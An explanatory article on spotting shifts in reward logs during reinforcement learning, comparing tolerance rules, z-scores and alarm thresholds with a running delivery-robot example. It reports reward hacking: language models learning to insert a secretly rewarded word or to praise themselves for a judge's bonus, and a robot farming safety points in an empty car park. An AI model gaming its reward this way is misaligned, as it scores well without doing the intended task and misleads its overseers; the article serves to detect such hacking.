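# Detecting deviation from an expected reward distribution in training logs

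## What does it mean to expect a certain distribution of rewards?

Reinforcement learning trains software, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, and a scoring program gives each action, or each finished attempt, a number called the reward. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. The people running the training usually record the rewards in a log. Detecting deviation from an expected reward distribution means comparing that log with what they expected it to look like, and raising an alarm when the difference is larger than chance would explain. The statistical methods are old and the data are already recorded, so most of the difficulty is in defining what to expect.

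The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training changes this rule. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, such as a single game of chess. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) models an episode as a finite sequence of time-steps that repeats with variations, such as a different starting state. A training run consists of all the episodes, sometimes millions, from the first version of the policy to the last. When the agent is a language model, an episode is typically one written answer to one prompt, and the trainer scores a batch of answers before each update.

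### What a reward log holds

In its simplest form, the log is one number per step or per episode, but in practice the software condenses it. Stable-Baselines3 is a library of ready-made training algorithms, and its *Logger* documentation page describes a reward figure that averages the last 100 episodes by default. The sample printout there shows an average training reward of -227 after 77,824 steps. Nobody can tell whether that is good without an expectation to compare it with.

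Many rewards are sums of components, and the log can record each component as well as the total. mjlab's *Rewards* describes a robot-training library in which designers give each component a name and a weight, such as a positive weight for staying alive and a small negative weight to penalize joint torque. The library adds up the weighted components and also logs each one separately for every episode, divided by the episode's duration so that long and short episodes can be compared. For language models, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* lists the mean and spread of each reward function, the weighted total, the spread of that total over the batch, and the fraction of samples whose prompt led to answers that all received the same reward.

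The running example is an invented delivery robot. Its reward has a task component, which gives points for delivering parcels on time, and a safety component, which gives points for keeping clear of people on the pavement. In an ordinary healthy episode, the robot earns about 10 points, 7 for the task and 3 for safety. Its designers have declared a target mix of 70% task and 30% safety. For simplicity, the safety component only adds points. With penalties, a component's share could exceed 100%, as when 10 task points and a safety penalty of 2 make a total of 8 and the task's share is 125%.

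### Why people watch rewards

The reward is a stand-in for what the designers want, which a program can rarely measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes it more operationally, as a model exploiting loopholes in the reward signal to score highly without doing the intended task. The delivery robot, for example, might learn to earn safety points all day by circling an empty car park, where there are no people to get too close to.

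*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (Prime Intellect, 2026) gives a real example on a very small scale. It asked a language model with about a billion parameters to write short passages under rules such as "no commas", and scored how well the model followed them. A hidden second component of the reward added to the score whenever the text contained the word "silver", which the prompt never mentioned. In many of the set-ups the model learned to insert the word anyway, because a few early answers had contained it by accident and training reinforced whatever had been rewarded.

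Training logs are worth checking for reward hacking because they record the reward that a hack earns. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025), a practitioner's guide, treats rewards that climb without limit as a likely sign of hacking. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* tells developers to check whether the agent favours a single reward component, which may be the easiest one to optimize, and suggests tracking statistics for each component. A later section covers the evidence on how often such checks catch real hacking.

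### Level, shape and mix

An expected distribution can mean three things. The simplest is a level, or expected mean, which is the sum of the rewards divided by the number of rewards. The robot's designers expect a mean of about 10 points per episode.

They can also expect the distribution to have a certain shape. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical value falls from the mean (precisely, the square root of the average squared distance). Suppose it is 2 points. If the rewards also follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, then about 68% of episodes earn between 8 and 12 points and about 95% earn between 6 and 14. Now suppose half the episodes earn exactly 8 points and the other half exactly 12, perhaps because the robot has two routes. The mean is still 10 and the standard deviation is still 2, but no episode earns close to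 10. The mean and standard deviation, the two numbers most logs report, therefore don't show whether the rewards form one cluster or two. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), a tutorial on statistics for reinforcement learning, cautions that measured performance may well have several peaks.

The spread of a reward can rise and then fall back while its mean keeps rising. A yes-or-no reward such as the one for "silver" has a variance (the squared standard deviation) of p(1 - p), where p is the fraction of answers that contain the word. The variance is zero when no answer has the word, 0.25 when half do, and zero again when all do. Prime Intellect measured the variance among answers to the same prompt and saw the same rise and fall. In every run where the hack took off, the variance peaked within two steps of when the word settled into more than half of the answers, then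 collapsed. Someone who checked the spread only before the hack began and after it was complete would therefore find nothing odd, although the mean of that component would have gone from near 0 to near 1.

The last kind of expectation is a mix, the share of the total reward that comes from each component. The mix doesn't depend on the level of reward, so the robot can have the expected 70/30 mix whether it earns 10 points an episode or 2. It can also average 10 points with a different mix, such as 9 from the task and 1 from safety.

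A component's share is calculated by pooling all the reward in a window, the most recent stretch of the log, rather than by averaging its shares in the individual episodes. Suppose one episode has 1 task point and 3 safety points, and another has 13 and 3. The pooled task share is 14 out of 20, or 70%, while the average of the two episodes' task shares (25% and 81%) is 53%. Shares can also differ from the weights the designers set, so 70/30 weights are not by themselves a reason to expect a 70/30 log. If the designers weight the task at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and the robot scores 0.5 on the task and a full 1.0 on safety, the weighted contributions are 0.35 and 0.30, so the task supplies about 54% of the reward.

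### Where the expectation comes from

The 70/30 target is a declared target, which means the designers decided what the correct figure was without basing it on data, possibly before the robot had moved at all.

Alternatively, the expected distribution can be measured from actual rewards. Their mean and spread form a baseline for judging new rewards, and this baseline can be fixed or rolling. *No Free Lunch But A Cheaper Supper* (2019), which presents a framework for detecting anomalies in data streams, describes a fixed reference group that collects observations during a probationary period and never changes afterwards. A rolling baseline moves with the data, so each new stretch is compared with the one just before it. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which is about drift in e-commerce data, implements both, using a static reference set for one dataset and a pair of windows that slide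 together for another.

The measured deviation depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose the robot's task share over the latest window is 80%. That is 10 percentage points above the declared target of 70%. It is 20 points above a baseline frozen early in the run, when the robot mostly stood still and collected safety points and the task share was 60%. But it is only about one point above a rolling baseline, because the share has hovered around 79% over the last few windows. All three comparisons are correct because each measures deviation from a different reference.

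Any of the sources can supply any of the expectations. Designers can declare a mean, and engineers can freeze the shape of the reward distribution from a reference run they believe was healthy. The frozen shape is a sound reference only if that belief is correct. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines its reference as the conditions under which operators know the model to perform satisfactorily. A baseline that nobody has vetted in this way includes any problems that were already present. One healthy run may also be a poor guide to the next. Deng and colleagues trained models repeatedly under identical recipes, changing only the random seed, and recorded the step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. When they used five runs to estimate the typical step for five others of the same recipe, the estimate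 was off by about 24% on average. This figure is for the timing of hacks, not reward levels, but it gives some idea of how much runs with the same recipe can differ by chance.

### Telling change from luck

Rewards vary even when their distribution hasn't changed, so an alarm needs a way to account for chance. The standard method starts from the null hypothesis that the new rewards come from the same distribution as the baseline and any difference is due to chance. The tester then calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one in the log if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value falls below a limit fixed in advance, often 0.05, the tester rejects the null hypothesis. A monitoring system raises its alarm at this point.

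Suppose the robot's last 25 episodes average 10.6 points instead of the expected 10. If the standard deviation is 2 and the episodes are independent and follow a bell curve, an average at least that high occurs by chance about 7 times in 100, so a test with a threshold of 0.05 would not flag it. Over 100 episodes, the same average would occur by chance only about once in 700 times, because averages over more episodes vary less.

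Such a test can go wrong in two ways. It raises a false alarm when it flags a change but nothing of the kind sought has happened. With a limit of 0.05, this should occur once in 20 tests of an unchanged log. The other error is a miss, when the test fails to flag a change that has happened. The test's power is its probability of catching a real change of a given size, so a power of 80% means missing one such change in five. For a fixed amount of data, a stricter limit reduces false alarms but increases misses, while more data or less noise raises the power without adding false alarms. Colas and colleagues stress that failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that there is no difference. In monitoring, this means that a test may raise no alarm only because the log is noisy.

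They also give an example of a false alarm, in which two algorithms that performed the same on a simulated running robot appeared to differ. With five runs of each algorithm, using different random seeds, the learning curves looked clearly separate, the p-value was 0.031, and a second test that does not assume a normal distribution also found one algorithm better.

### Changed, or bad?

The last few paragraphs are about whether the rewards changed, but we can't determine from a p-value whether the change is bad.

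The robot's task share could rise from 70% to 80% because it has started taking less care near pedestrians. It could also rise because the robot has found quicker routes and delivers more parcels, raising the task component from 7 points to 12 while safety stays at 3. Because the share is the same in both cases, a rewards test can correctly detect a change without helping the designers decide whether to stop the run.

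Behaviour can also be bad without changing, if the exploit was there from the start. In another of Prime Intellect's experiments, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and one of the secretly rewarded words was "whisper", which already appeared in about 84% of the stories before training. A baseline fixed on the first day would have included that rate as normal.

The same distinction arises in monitoring finished models. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a warning system should flag harmful shifts and ignore benign ones. It tests a quantity such as accuracy, where a fall is bad by definition. Greenberg and Mannor likewise look for falling rewards in an agent that is no longer training, though they add that their set-up can be modified to look for any change. The distinction is harder to draw during training, because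 rewards are supposed to rise as the agent learns and a successful hack raises them too.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a rising score may reflect progress or exploitation, because the true quality of an output is usually unobservable. To get round this, they built a case where they could tell the two apart. One language model judged the answers of another, and the reward was the judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer showed a planted quirk, such as praising itself. In the runs where hacking took hold, the total reward kept climbing while the ordinary score stalled or fell. On a benchmark of health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without any planted quirk, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

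## How do tolerance rules and z-scores turn a reward log into alarms?

Both rules first reduce a stretch of the log to one percentage per component. A tolerance rule then subtracts a target from that percentage and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a fixed number of percentage points. A z-score rule subtracts the mean of a baseline and divides by the baseline's standard deviation, which scales the difference by how much the percentage usually varies.

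### From rewards to shares

The calculation begins by adding up each component over the window. For the delivery robot, let T be all the task points from the last 100 episodes and S all the safety points. Then:

task share = 100 × T / (T + S)

safety share = 100 × S / (T + S)

With more components, each one's share is its points divided by the sum for all components. If the robot earned 760 task points and 240 safety points in the window, the shares are 76% and 24%. Penalties can make the shares useless. For example, 10 task points and a penalty of 9.5 sum to 0.5, so the task's share is 2,000%.

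Shares don't depend on the level of reward. *A critical comparison of handling zeros in high-dimensional compositional count data* (2026) lists this property, scale invariance, among the principles for analysing compositions, which are sets of parts with a fixed sum. An alarm on shares will therefore miss a fall that reduces both components by the same proportion, so the total needs its own alarm.

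### The tolerance rule

The tolerance rule raises an alarm when

|share − target| > tolerance

where the vertical bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. With a target of 70% and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the robot's task share of 76% is 6 points too high, so the alarm fires.

RewardGuard, a company that sells monitoring tools for reinforcement learning, offers this rule as a free Python package. The package is new, and PyPI's *recent updates for rewardguard* (2026) lists five releases between 6 and 16 April 2026. According to its package page, the software extracts rewards from the training log, calculates their actual distribution, compares it with the one the user expected, and recommends new weights for the reward components.

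The example on that page sets the tolerance at 5 points and the target at 60% for component A and 40% for component B. The sample report covers 50 episodes, in which A supplied 75.2% of the reward and B supplied 24.8%. The differences are +15.2 and −15.2 points, about three times the tolerance, and the report marks both components as imbalanced.

This calculation doesn't account for how much the shares normally vary. A 15.2-point gap gives the same result whether it comes from 50 very similar episodes or from a few outliers.

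### The z-score

The z-score does take variation into account. Its formula is

z = (share − baseline mean) / baseline standard deviation

and the alarm fires when |z| exceeds a threshold. Suppose the engineers calculate the robot's task share in 20 earlier windows that they believe were healthy, and find a mean of 72% and a standard deviation of 2 points. The new share of 76% has a z-score of (76 − 72) / 2 = 2. With a threshold of 2.5 there is no alarm, although the tolerance rule raised one on the same data.

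The standard deviation must describe the same kind of quantity as the value being judged. In the previous section's example, 25 episodes averaged 0.6 points more than expected, and single episodes had a standard deviation of 2. The standard deviation of an average of 25 independent episodes is 2 divided by the square root of 25, or 0.4, so the correct z-score is 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5. Dividing by 2 instead gives 0.3, which makes the difference look negligible. Someone who compares a window's average with the spread of single episodes will therefore miss clear changes.

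The formula also works for numbers that aren't shares, such as the total reward. Weights & Biases (W&B), a service for recording training runs, offers a z-score alert for any number developers log. The defaults listed in its reference page, W&B's *MetricZScoreFilter*, are a window of 30, a threshold of 3 and a direction of "any", so both unusually high and unusually low values count. To watch the robot's mix this way, its engineers would have to calculate the task share themselves and log it as a metric.

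W&B's *automation events*, the guide to the alert, describes the 30 in one place as runs in the project and in another as logged values. Comparing the robot's current run with 30 others would detect an unusual run, while comparing its latest value with the last 30 would detect a recent change. According to the guide, each run's values go into a separate window, which fits the second reading, but its worked example, a run whose accuracy is well above that of other runs, fits the first. An engineer could find out which reading is right by logging a made-up metric with a jump in it and seeing when the alert fires.

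Including the value under test in the window also makes an extreme value harder to detect, because it pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation. With n values in the window, the largest possible z-score for any of them is (n − 1) / √n, if the standard deviation uses the usual n − 1 formula. This limit is about 5.3 for a window of 30, so a threshold of 3 can still trigger an alarm. For a window of 10 it is about 2.8, so no value can reach a threshold of 3.

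A W&B automation can fire at most once per run in 24 hours, so if a harmless fluctuation triggers it in the first hour, a serious change later that day will not produce a second message.

The default settings are mostly conventions. Apache Beam, a general data-processing framework, has a z-score detector with a default threshold of 3. Its documentation, *apache_beam.ml.anomaly.detectors.zscore module*, attributes this threshold to the "commonly used 3-sigma rule" (sigma is the standard deviation). The detector's default window is 1,000 values, compared with 30 at W&B. The next section covers how these choices affect the rates of false alarms and misses.

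### RewardGuard's paid tier

RewardGuard's paid package adds a z-score detector. According to RewardGuard, the monitor uses the first 300 steps to estimate the normal ratio of the components, and only then starts returning a reading after every step. It calculates the ratios over a rolling window of 200 steps and flags a component when its z-score reaches 2.5.

The user must also declare a target mix, such as 70/30, but the z-scores measure distance from the baseline that the monitor learned in the warm-up. If the robot's task share was 60% during the warm-up and stays there, its z-score will be near zero even though the share is 10 points below the 70% target. RewardGuard doesn't explain whether or how the target affects detection. It may matter only for the paid tier's automatic reweighting, which a later section covers.

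A 300-step warm-up is only 0.06% of RewardGuard's example training run of 500,000 steps. It fits one full 200-step window and half of another without overlap, which is very little data for estimating how much the share normally varies from window to window.

The monitor converts the largest z-score into an "alignment score" with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score above 0.75 is flagged "ok", a score above 0.5 is flagged "warning", and anything lower is flagged "critical". The package page doesn't give the curve's midpoint or steepness, so users can't work out which z-score produces which flag.

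The vendor must have shifted the sigmoid, because the plain version, 1 / (1 + e^z), equals 0.5 when z is 0 and would make a perfectly normal log "critical". If the midpoint were at the flagging threshold of 2.5, the score would be 1 / (1 + e^(z − 2.5)) and warnings would begin at a z-score of about 1.4. Doubling the steepness with the same midpoint would raise that to about 1.95.

"Alignment score" is also too strong a name for this quantity. It is a rescaled z-score, so a high value means only that the recent log resembles the warm-up. An agent that was already exploiting a loophole in the first 300 steps and continued in the same way would score close to 1.

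The last statistic, "drift velocity", is the slope of a line fitted to the 30 most recent scores. A negative slope means the scores are getting worse. RewardGuard presents drift velocity as a way to tell a trend from a spike.

RewardGuard has published no validation of either detector on its package pages or in the two posts that announced the product. A useful validation would measure how often the alarms fire on healthy runs and how many known cases of reward hacking they catch. RewardGuard's *Stop Reward Hacking Before It Breaks Your Model* (2026) claims that the software detects deviations "with high precision" but gives no test data. The package pages are good evidence only of how the vendor describes its product.

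### Why two flags can be one fact

The free tier's sample report marked two components as imbalanced, by +15.2 and −15.2 points. The second imbalance follows from the first, because when two shares must add up to 100%, one can't rise without the other falling by the same amount.

The same is true of z-scores. Because the safety share is always 100 minus the task share, its baseline mean is 100 minus the task's baseline mean, and so:

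safety share − safety mean = (100 − task share) − (100 − task mean) = −(task share − task mean)

The task and safety shares have the same standard deviation, because subtracting every value from 100 doesn't change the spread. Their z-scores therefore have the same size and opposite signs. Suppose the robot's task shares in five baseline windows were 68, 70, 69, 71 and 72, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 1.58. The safety shares were then 32, 30, 31, 29 and 28, with a mean of 30 and the same standard deviation. If the next window splits 75/25, the z-scores are +3.16 for task and −3.16 for safety.

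RewardGuard's sample output for its paid tier doesn't fit this rule. It shows shares of 68.3% for the task and 31.7% for safety, with z-scores of −0.4 and +2.8. If these were z-scores of the shares, the task share's standard deviation would have to be seven times the safety share's, but the two must be equal because the shares sum to 100%. The same numbers appear in both the earlier and later versions of the package page.

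One possible explanation is that the software calculates z-scores from each component's raw points. Task points could then be slightly below their usual level while safety points are far above theirs. The numbers could also be placeholders, not results from a real run. One reason to suspect this is that the same sample multiplies the safety weight by 1.24 even though safety's share is already above a 70/30 target.

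Raw points usually rise as an agent learns. If the robot doubled both its task points and its safety points, z-scores of the raw points could trigger alarms for both components, while z-scores of the shares would stay at zero. A developer needs to know which statistic the software uses to tell whether an alarm means that the mix has changed or only that the agent has improved.

With three or more components, a rise in one share still forces the others down in total, but the fall can be spread among them. If a 60/25/15 mix becomes 66/22/12, a 5-point tolerance flags only the first component, although all three have moved. The number of flags is therefore a poor measure of how many things have gone wrong.

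Measuring relative change also affects which component triggers an alarm. When a 70/30 mix of task and safety reward becomes 74/26, each share moves by 4 points, but in relative terms the task share grows by 5.7% and the safety share shrinks by 13.3%. An alarm set at a 10% relative change would fire only for safety. W&B's alert for changes between two recent windows uses relative change by default, so someone who logs shares there can easily get this one-sided alarm.

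### What each rule ignores

Factories have long distinguished control limits from specification limits. JMP's *Control Limits in Control Chart Builder* (2026), from the manual of a statistics program, describes control limits as calculated by the software from process data, to help an engineer see that the process has changed. Specification limits define what is acceptable and come from the customer or the design. A z-score threshold corresponds to a control limit, and a tolerance around a declared target corresponds to a specification limit.

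A tolerance doesn't account for noise, which varies with window length. Suppose the robot's task share has a standard deviation of 4 points in windows of 25 episodes. In windows of 100 independent episodes, it would be about 2 points. A tolerance of 5 points is then 1.25 standard deviations for the short window and 2.5 for the long one, so chance variation is much more likely to trigger an alarm with the short window.

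A fixed tolerance also works badly for small components. If the robot had a third component for smooth driving, with a target of 2%, that component could disappear and its share would be only 2 points off target, too little to trigger an alarm with a 5-point tolerance.

A z-score doesn't measure whether a change is large enough to matter. When the baseline is very steady, even a trivial change is many standard deviations. RewardGuard's sample output illustrates this, however its z-score is calculated. The safety component's z-score of +2.8 is above the threshold of 2.5, but its share is only 1.7 percentage points from a 70/30 target, well within the free tier's tolerance.

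In the table below, the robot's target and its baseline mean are both 70%, the tolerance is 5 points and the z-score threshold is 2.5.

| Task share | Baseline standard deviation | z-score | Tolerance rule | z-score rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 0.5 points | +4 | no alarm | alarm |
| 77% | 4 points | +1.75 | alarm | no alarm |
| 78% | 2 points | +4 | alarm | alarm |

An obvious remedy is to require both conditions, which in the table would leave only the alarm in the last row. Cloudflare, which protects websites, does this in its alerts for sudden rises in suspicious requests. Galicova, in *Introducing thresholds in Security Event Alerting*, explains that the company originally used a z-score alone, with a threshold of 3.5 chosen by analysing its customers' data. This failed for websites that had received no suspicious requests for a long time. Their mean and standard deviation were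 both zero, which put the first few requests infinitely many standard deviations from the mean, so five harmless requests were enough to send an alert.

Leaving the zeros out of the baseline didn't help. If a site jumped from zero to 1,000 requests, the spike was the only value left, so it equaled the mean and its z-score was zero. Cloudflare settled on a rule that sends an alert only if the z-score is above 3.5 and the count is above 200. A fixed count alone would not have been enough, because a busy site may exceed 200 on an ordinary day.

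Reward logs can produce the same infinite z-score. In the Prime Intellect experiment with the secretly rewarded word "silver", a baseline taken before the word first appeared would have had a mean and standard deviation of zero for that component. A single accidental "silver" would then set off the alarm. Requiring a minimum size, such as 5% of answers, would prevent this, but the warning would come only after the word had begun to spread.

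For the robot, if the target equals the baseline mean and both conditions are required, the alarm fires only when the share has moved by more than both the tolerance and the z-score threshold times the standard deviation. With a tolerance of 5 points and a threshold of 2.5, the tolerance is the stricter condition when the standard deviation is below 2 points, and the z-score is stricter when it is above 2.

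The combined rule can miss large changes when the target and the baseline mean are far apart. Suppose the target is still 70%, but the baseline mean is 60% with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the task share jumps from 60% to 74%, its z-score is 7, but the rule raises no alarm because 74% is within 5 points of the target. Engineers can catch such changes by also measuring the distance from the baseline mean, which here is 14 points and would trigger an alarm.

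## How does the threshold trade false alarms against missed changes?

A higher z-score threshold causes fewer false alarms but slows detection. Small differences in the threshold matter a lot. For example, on a healthy log, RewardGuard's default of 2.5 causes more than four times as many false alarms as the conventional 3.

The theory for comparing thresholds comes from manufacturing. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched the first modern control chart in a memorandum in May 1924, according to *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a chapter of NIST's statistics handbook. A control chart plots successive measurements against an upper and a lower limit, and any point outside them counts as an alarm. Shewhart placed the limits k standard deviations above and below the mean, so k is a z-score threshold, which industry settled on setting to 3.

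The calculations below assume that the checks are independent, that healthy values follow a normal distribution, and that the baseline's mean and standard deviation are exactly right. Real reward logs often break these assumptions, as the next section explains, so the results are a best case.

### Run length

Run length is the average number of checks until an alarm fires. It should be long while the log is healthy and short once something has gone wrong. If every check has the same probability p of raising an alarm, the run length is 1/p.

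With a threshold of 3, a healthy value has a probability of 0.00135 of landing above the upper limit and the same probability of landing below the lower one, so p is 0.0027 and the run length is about 370 checks. If the checks depend on each other, *Statistical process control via p-values* (Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proves a minimum run length of only about half that.

The same formula gives the average time to catch a change. If the mean shifts up by one standard deviation and stays there, the upper limit is two standard deviations above the new mean. Each check then has a probability of about 0.023 of raising an alarm, so the average wait is 44 checks. The table shows these calculations for three thresholds.

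| Threshold | False alarms per check | Average checks to a false alarm | Average checks to catch a shift of one standard deviation | Chance of at least one false alarm in 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 22 | 6 | 99% |
| 2.5 | 1.2% | 81 | 15 | 71% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 370 | 44 | 24% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 makes false alarms 17 times rarer but detection seven times slower. The better choice depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a late detection.

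The time it takes to detect a change also depends on the size of the change. With a threshold of 3, NIST gives an average wait of 155 checks for a shift of half a standard deviation, but only two for a shift of three standard deviations. Someone who expects large faults can therefore use a high threshold with almost no added delay. CUSUM, a method covered in a later section, finds small shifts faster by adding up small deviations over time.

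These averages also apply only if the change lasts. With a threshold of 3, a single check misses a one-standard-deviation shift about 98% of the time, so catching it usually takes many checks. If the shift lasts for just 10 checks, the chance of catching it is 83% with a threshold of 2, 50% with 2.5 and 21% with 3.

### Many checks in one run

With a threshold of 2.5, each healthy check has a probability p of about 1.2% of raising a false alarm. The probability of getting through t healthy checks without a false alarm is (1 − p)^t. For 100 checks, this is 0.9876^100, or about 29%, so there is a 71% chance of at least one false alarm.

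Run length is an average, and the time to the first false alarm varies widely between healthy logs. At a run length of 370 checks, about half of healthy logs will have had a false alarm by check 257 and 63% by check 370, while a few will go more than a thousand checks without one.

With a run length of 370 checks, the time between false alarms depends on how often the checks happen. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a factory that takes 30 samples an hour, so a run length of 370 means a false alarm about every 12.3 hours. The paper judged standard control charts inadequate there because they would have stopped production far too often. Part of the problem was that the measurements were correlated, so false alarms would probably have been more frequent than the theoretical rate.

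Training software can check far more often than a factory. RewardGuard's paid monitor returns a result at every step after its warm-up, which makes 499,700 checks in its example run of 500,000 steps. If its z-scores behaved as the theory assumes, a threshold of 2.5 would flag about 6,200 steps of a healthy run. Many of those flags would come in clusters, because two consecutive 200-step windows share 199 steps. But even checking only windows that don't overlap would produce about 31 false alarms in about 2,500 checks.

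A training run also ends, which changes what run length can mean. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* deals with short production runs, where production may stop before the chart raises an alarm.

The 2026 paper therefore uses a truncated average, which counts a run of I checks with no alarm as I + 1. For a healthy run of 100 checks and a threshold of 3, the truncated average is about 88, compared with 370 for the usual average. A threshold of 3 also has a 40% chance of missing a one-standard-deviation shift that begins 40 checks before the run ends.

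Alarms can also fire more often than the theory predicts. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) tested an alarm on the blood measurements of heart-attack patients. At one setting the run length was 180 measurements, which implies a 28% chance of a false alarm within the first 60, but the alarm fired for 39% of the patients who survived. A much stricter setting lowered the predicted chance to 5%, but the alarm still fired for 23% of survivors. The paper concludes that survivors' potassium levels do change, but by less. Similarly, if an alarm fires too often on a supposedly healthy training run, the rewards may have changed harmlessly or the assumptions behind the threshold may be wrong.

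### Many metrics at once

Watching more metrics raises the false-alarm rate, just as checking more often does. Suppose the delivery robot's engineers watch ten unrelated metrics, each with a threshold of 2.5. The chance of at least one false alarm at any one check is 1 − 0.9876^10, or about 12%. A false alarm then comes every eight or nine checks on average, instead of every 81.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Bringing the combined rate for all ten metrics back to 1.2% means allowing each metric only 0.12%, which requires a threshold of about 3.23. This higher threshold leads to more missed changes. If one metric shifts by one standard deviation, its alarm now takes about 78 checks to fire instead of 15.

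The correction works because the chance of at least one false alarm in m tests is at most m times the chance in a single test. Nguyen and Wang apply this bound to successive checks over time. It holds even when the tests depend on each other, so an engineer could use it to limit the risk for a whole run. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 100 checks to at most 5%, the engineer would set each check's false alarm rate to 0.05%, which requires a threshold of about 3.48. At that threshold, a one-standard-deviation shift would take about 150 checks to catch on average, and a 100-check run with the shift present from the start would end without an alarm about half the time.

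The Bonferroni correction is needlessly strict when metrics overlap. The z-scores of the robot's task and safety shares, for example, always cross the threshold together, so they count as one test. Correcting for two tests would raise the threshold from 2.5 to about 2.74. False alarms would fall to about 0.6% of checks, half the rate the engineers had accepted, but a one-standard-deviation shift would take about 24 checks to catch instead of 15.

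The number of tests affects how much evidence a flag provides. For example, *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* compared 41 hospitals at the 5% level and, after correcting for extra variation between hospitals, flagged one as worse than expected and one as better. Chance alone would flag about two of the 41 at that level, so neither flag is strong evidence that a hospital is unusual.

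Adding more rules for the same metric has a similar effect. Many factories supplement Shewhart's limits with the Western Electric rules, which also raise an alarm for suspicious patterns, such as eight points in a row on the same side of the mean. These rules make a chart more sensitive to gradual drift, but NIST warns that they reduce the average time to a false alarm from 371 points to about 92, which is not much better than a plain threshold of 2.5.

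### The false-alarm rate of a tolerance

A tolerance rule also has a false-alarm rate, although the person who sets the tolerance may never calculate it. Calculating it requires the standard deviation of the share, which depends on the window length.

For a simple case, suppose each step pays exactly one point, which goes to the task with a probability of 70% and to safety with a probability of 30%. Over a window of n independent steps, the standard deviation of the task share in percentage points is:

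100 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

With 200 steps, the standard deviation of the share is 3.2 points. A 5-point tolerance is therefore about 1.54 standard deviations, and by the normal approximation a healthy log will exceed it in about 12% of windows. An exact count gives a little under 11%, because the share can only move in half-point steps. With 1,000 steps, the standard deviation falls to 1.4 points, and the same tolerance gives a false alarm in only about 0.06% of windows.

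Over a run of 500,000 steps split into non-overlapping windows, the short window would produce about 300 false alarms, and the long one would probably produce none. Shortening the window to get faster warnings while leaving the tolerance at 5 points could make a reliable alarm useless.

| Steps in window | Standard deviation of the share | False alarms with a 5-point tolerance | Change needed to reach a z-score of 2.5 |
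|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.2 points | 12% of windows | 8.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 0.06% of windows | 3.6 points |
| 10,000 | 0.46 points | practically none | 1.1 points |
| 100,000 | 0.14 points | practically none | 0.36 points |

Most real rewards are less regular than this. If the robot earned a point at only one step in ten, a 200-step window would contain only about 20 points. The standard deviation of the share would be about 10 percentage points, and a 5-point tolerance would trigger a false alarm in roughly half of all healthy windows. The share varies less when a window contains more separate rewards, so engineers should measure the standard deviation from healthy windows of the length they plan to use.

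Longer windows also respond more slowly. Suppose the true task share jumps from 70% to 80%. Ignoring noise, the share in a rolling window reaches the 75% limit once half of the window's steps come after the jump. That takes 100 steps for a 200-step window and 500 steps for a 1,000-step window.

For small, lasting changes, the extra data can more than make up for this. Suppose the engineers keep a threshold of 3 but make each window four times as long. The standard deviation halves, so a shift that used to be one standard deviation is now two. The average time to catch it falls from 44 short windows to about six long ones, which contain as much data as 25 short windows. False alarms also become rarer because there are fewer checks. For a large change, the short window is better because it can trigger an alarm before the long one is full.

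The last column of the table shows the opposite problem. With a window of 100,000 steps, a task share of 70.5% has a z-score of about 3.5, so the rule raises an alarm for a deviation of half a percentage point. The change may well be real, but few designers would stop a run for it. Requiring a minimum deviation, as the combined rule described earlier does, prevents such alarms.

Very large windows can also make the standard-deviation formula misleading. Quality engineers use the same formula to set limits for percentages, as *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* does for the share of positive tests. The formula accounts only for random sampling variation within each sample. If the underlying percentage also varies a little from day to day, the limits for a large sample will be too narrow and too many points will fall outside them. Laney's method measures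 how much consecutive points differ and adjusts the limits accordingly.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

SAS, a maker of statistical software, lists three ways to design a CUSUM chart that apply equally well to a z-score threshold. Engineers can choose the run lengths they want, choose acceptable probabilities of false alarms and missed changes, or minimize the expected cost. Costs are the hardest to estimate, but they give a reason to prefer one run length to another.

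For the robot, suppose a needless stop costs $400 in idle computers and engineers' time. An undetected fault wastes $200 of training at every check until someone catches it. The engineers expect about 500 healthy checks before a fault appears, and they expect the fault to shift the task share by one standard deviation. The expected cost is then:

$400 × 500 × (false-alarm rate per check) + $200 × (average checks to catch the fault)

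| Threshold | Cost of needless stops | Cost of slow detection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9,100 | $1,300 | $10,400 |
| 2.5 | $2,500 | $3,000 | $5,500 |
| 3 | $500 | $8,800 | $9,300 |

Of the three thresholds, 2.5 gives the lowest loss. The minimum is near 2.55, but any threshold between 2.4 and 2.7 gives a loss at most about 8% higher, so rough estimates of the loss from each kind of error are enough.

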